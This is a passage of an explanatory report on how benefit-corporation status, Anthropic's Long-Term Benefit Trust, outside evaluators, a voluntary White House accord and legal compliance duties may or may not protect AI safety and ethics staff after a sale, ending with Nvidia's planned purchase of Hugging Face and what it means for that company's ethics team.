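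Benefit corporation status offers almost no protection after a sale. In Delaware, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for failing to balance the company's public purpose against shareholders' financial interests, so a buyer that owns every share is the only one who can sue. The buyer can also vote to drop the public purpose. A company can do this without a new owner, too. xAI began as a benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023 and gave up that status in 2024, before either of its mergers.

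Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which ordinary shareholders do not control, holds a special class of shares that lets its trustees elect a majority of the board. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. Someone who bought a large block of ordinary shares would therefore not gain the power to replace the directors the trust had chosen.

However, when Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and that the required majority would rise as the trust gained power. It did not give the percentages, which matter because a buyer with 80% of the votes could change the trust alone if the threshold were 75%, but would need other shareholders to agree if it were 85%.

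The trust therefore has the most power before a sale, when a board it has mostly chosen can refuse to sign. Once the board agrees to a merger, the trust keeps its powers only if the terms preserve its special shares or the company's charter lets it block the deal. Anthropic and some groups of long-standing shareholders can enforce the trust agreement, but Anthropic's safety staff and the public cannot.

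A stock market listing would probably make the trust harder to change, because many more investors would share the votes. Anthropic would also have to publish the rules for changing it. The listing would put more pressure on the directors to increase profits, but the trust would still elect most of them. But the trust only decides who sits on the board. Directors who care about safety could still break up a team, as happened at OpenAI while a non-profit controlled the company.

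### Voluntary steps in 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI laboratories to let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic committed to doing so, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would too. A new owner cannot dismiss an evaluator who works for another organisation, which is a clear advantage over an ethics team. But the owner can stop renewing the contract or close the evaluator's account, much as Google closed DeepMind Health's review panel.

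The evaluators would be safer with a fixed term of several years, a right to publish, and a contract that their own organisation could enforce in court. They would also need safety staff inside the laboratory to tell them what was worth testing. If a buyer dismissed those staff but kept the evaluators, the evaluators could run their tests and still miss a change that nobody had told them about.

On 29 September Donald Trump and six companies, including Google, OpenAI and xAI, signed a White House accord on AI. The companies promised to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. These are sensible measures, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a buyer of one of the companies could ignore it without legal penalty. An owner who controls the board also controls who sits on the committee.

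### Whether required functions become paperwork

A compulsory function can be decoupled from product decisions, just as a voluntary one can. A company can appoint a compliance officer, complete every form and build its products exactly as it would have otherwise. Legal duties also cost money that could pay for more useful work. X says the FTC's privacy order costs it about $4 million a year. That would employ eight ethics specialists at $500,000 each. Staff whose job is to satisfy a law also tend to check only what the law lists.

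Such laws should be written carefully for these reasons, but even a badly run function leaves records that an outsider can demand. The public knows far more about the collapse of Twitter's privacy programme than about the loss of its ethics research, because the order required an audit, and the auditor and former employees later testified under oath. A legal duty also gives staff stronger grounds to object to a plan, as the order did for Twitter's security engineers.

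This defence only works if someone outside the company reads the records and acts on them. A published safety plan, for example, does little unless a regulator compares it with what the company does. It is too early to say how well Article 41 works. X dismissed most of its safety staff before the Digital Services Act's duties applied to it, and none of the three breaches for which the European Commission fined X in December 2025 concerned its compliance function.

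### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, announced on 3 September 2026 that it would buy Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data, for $12.93 billion. About $11.9 billion of this pays for the company and about $1 billion is for shares meant to persuade employees to stay, according to TechRadar's *'The planets aligned'*. The companies expect to complete the sale in the first half of 2027, so Hugging Face still had its old owners in mid-November 2026.

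Hugging Face also has an established ethics team, so this case is useful to follow from the start. Its Machine Learning and Society team had existed for three years by June 2025, according to Hugging Face (2025). In October 2025 Hugging Face listed four members: Yacine Jernite, the head; Giada Pistilli, the principal ethicist; Sasha Luccioni, who led work on AI and the climate; and Lucie-Aimée Kaffee, who researched EU policy. They worked closely with Margaret Mitchell, the company's chief ethics scientist, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team until Google dismissed her in 2021. The list is a year old, so some of these people may have left.

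NVIDIA made several promises about the platform when it announced the deal. Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), a page that tracks whether executives keep their word, finds three of them in Nvidia's filing with the US financial regulator:

- Hugging Face will stay open to the whole AI industry.
- People can keep uploading and downloading the models and data they choose.
- The platform will continue to support other companies' chips.

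The page attributes a fourth promise, that nobody will have to use Nvidia's hardware, to the personal account of Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. But the company also made this promise in the announcement on its website, which is less formal than the filing.

None of the four promises mentions the ethics staff, and nothing public shows what Nvidia plans for them. The closest to an assurance is a statement that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, made to CNBC. According to the German broadcaster DW, he said that he, his two co-founders and all the staff would join Nvidia and run an "independently neutral platform" there. The reported statement implies that the ethics team will move too, but it doesn't cover how long they will have jobs or whether they can publish what they like.

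The researchers' independence is the more immediate worry. Nvidia says it contributes more open models and data to Hugging Face than anyone else, including over 500 models. After the sale, researchers who study the platform's models will often be studying their employer's products. Research on AI's energy use could be even more awkward, because Nvidia sells the chips that use the energy. The company could keep every member of the team and discourage only this part of their work.

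Huang resigned on 11 November 2026, before the deal closed. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia names CFO Colette Kress interim CEO after Jensen Huang's resignation* reports that the new chair, Harvey Jones, expected the company's commitments to customers to continue uninterrupted. Delangue promised to keep fighting for open-source AI, but Hugging Face gave no details of any talks with Kress, according to Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?* (2026). DeepMind Health's panel warned in 2018 that a new chief executive might not keep the old one's promises, and at Nvidia this may happen before the deal closes.

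The promises in the filing remain Nvidia's even if its management changes, but they are statements to investors. If Nvidia later made the platform worse for rival chips, its shareholders might claim that the company had misled them. A developer who used those chips would have a much weaker case, and an ethics researcher who lost her job would have no case based on these promises.

Few of the laws discussed here would help either. Hugging Face is probably too small for the Digital Services Act to require a compliance function. It has more than 18 million users worldwide by Nvidia's count, and although the Act also counts visitors without accounts, it counts only people in the EU. The user threshold applies to each service separately, so Nvidia's ownership would not change this. The GDPR does apply to Hugging Face's European users. If the company must have a data protection officer, the GDPR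 would protect that person but not the ethicists. There is no public sign that Hugging Face has trained a model large enough to fall under the Californian or New York law. Nvidia signed the White House accord, but nobody can enforce it.

The US Department of Justice may have the most power over the deal. It has asked whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a fundamental way of distributing AI, according to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. It has also examined Nvidia's December 2025 purchase of SchedMD, whose free software helps run supercomputers. Nvidia made a similar promise of open access in that deal. If the department sued Nvidia over Hugging Face, a settlement could make the promises about rival chips enforceable in court. But competition law would give the department little reason to seek the same protection for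 ethics research.

The protection of Hugging Face's ethics staff therefore depends mostly on what Nvidia wants and on their own ability to leave. Nvidia is offering about $1 billion in shares to keep employees, which suggests it values at least some of them, though it has not said who will receive the shares. The team's published papers, data and tests would remain available if the team were closed, because others can copy them. Until the sale closes, Hugging Face can also ask for a written promise that its researchers can publish findings about Nvidia's products, with an outside organisation given the right to enforce it.
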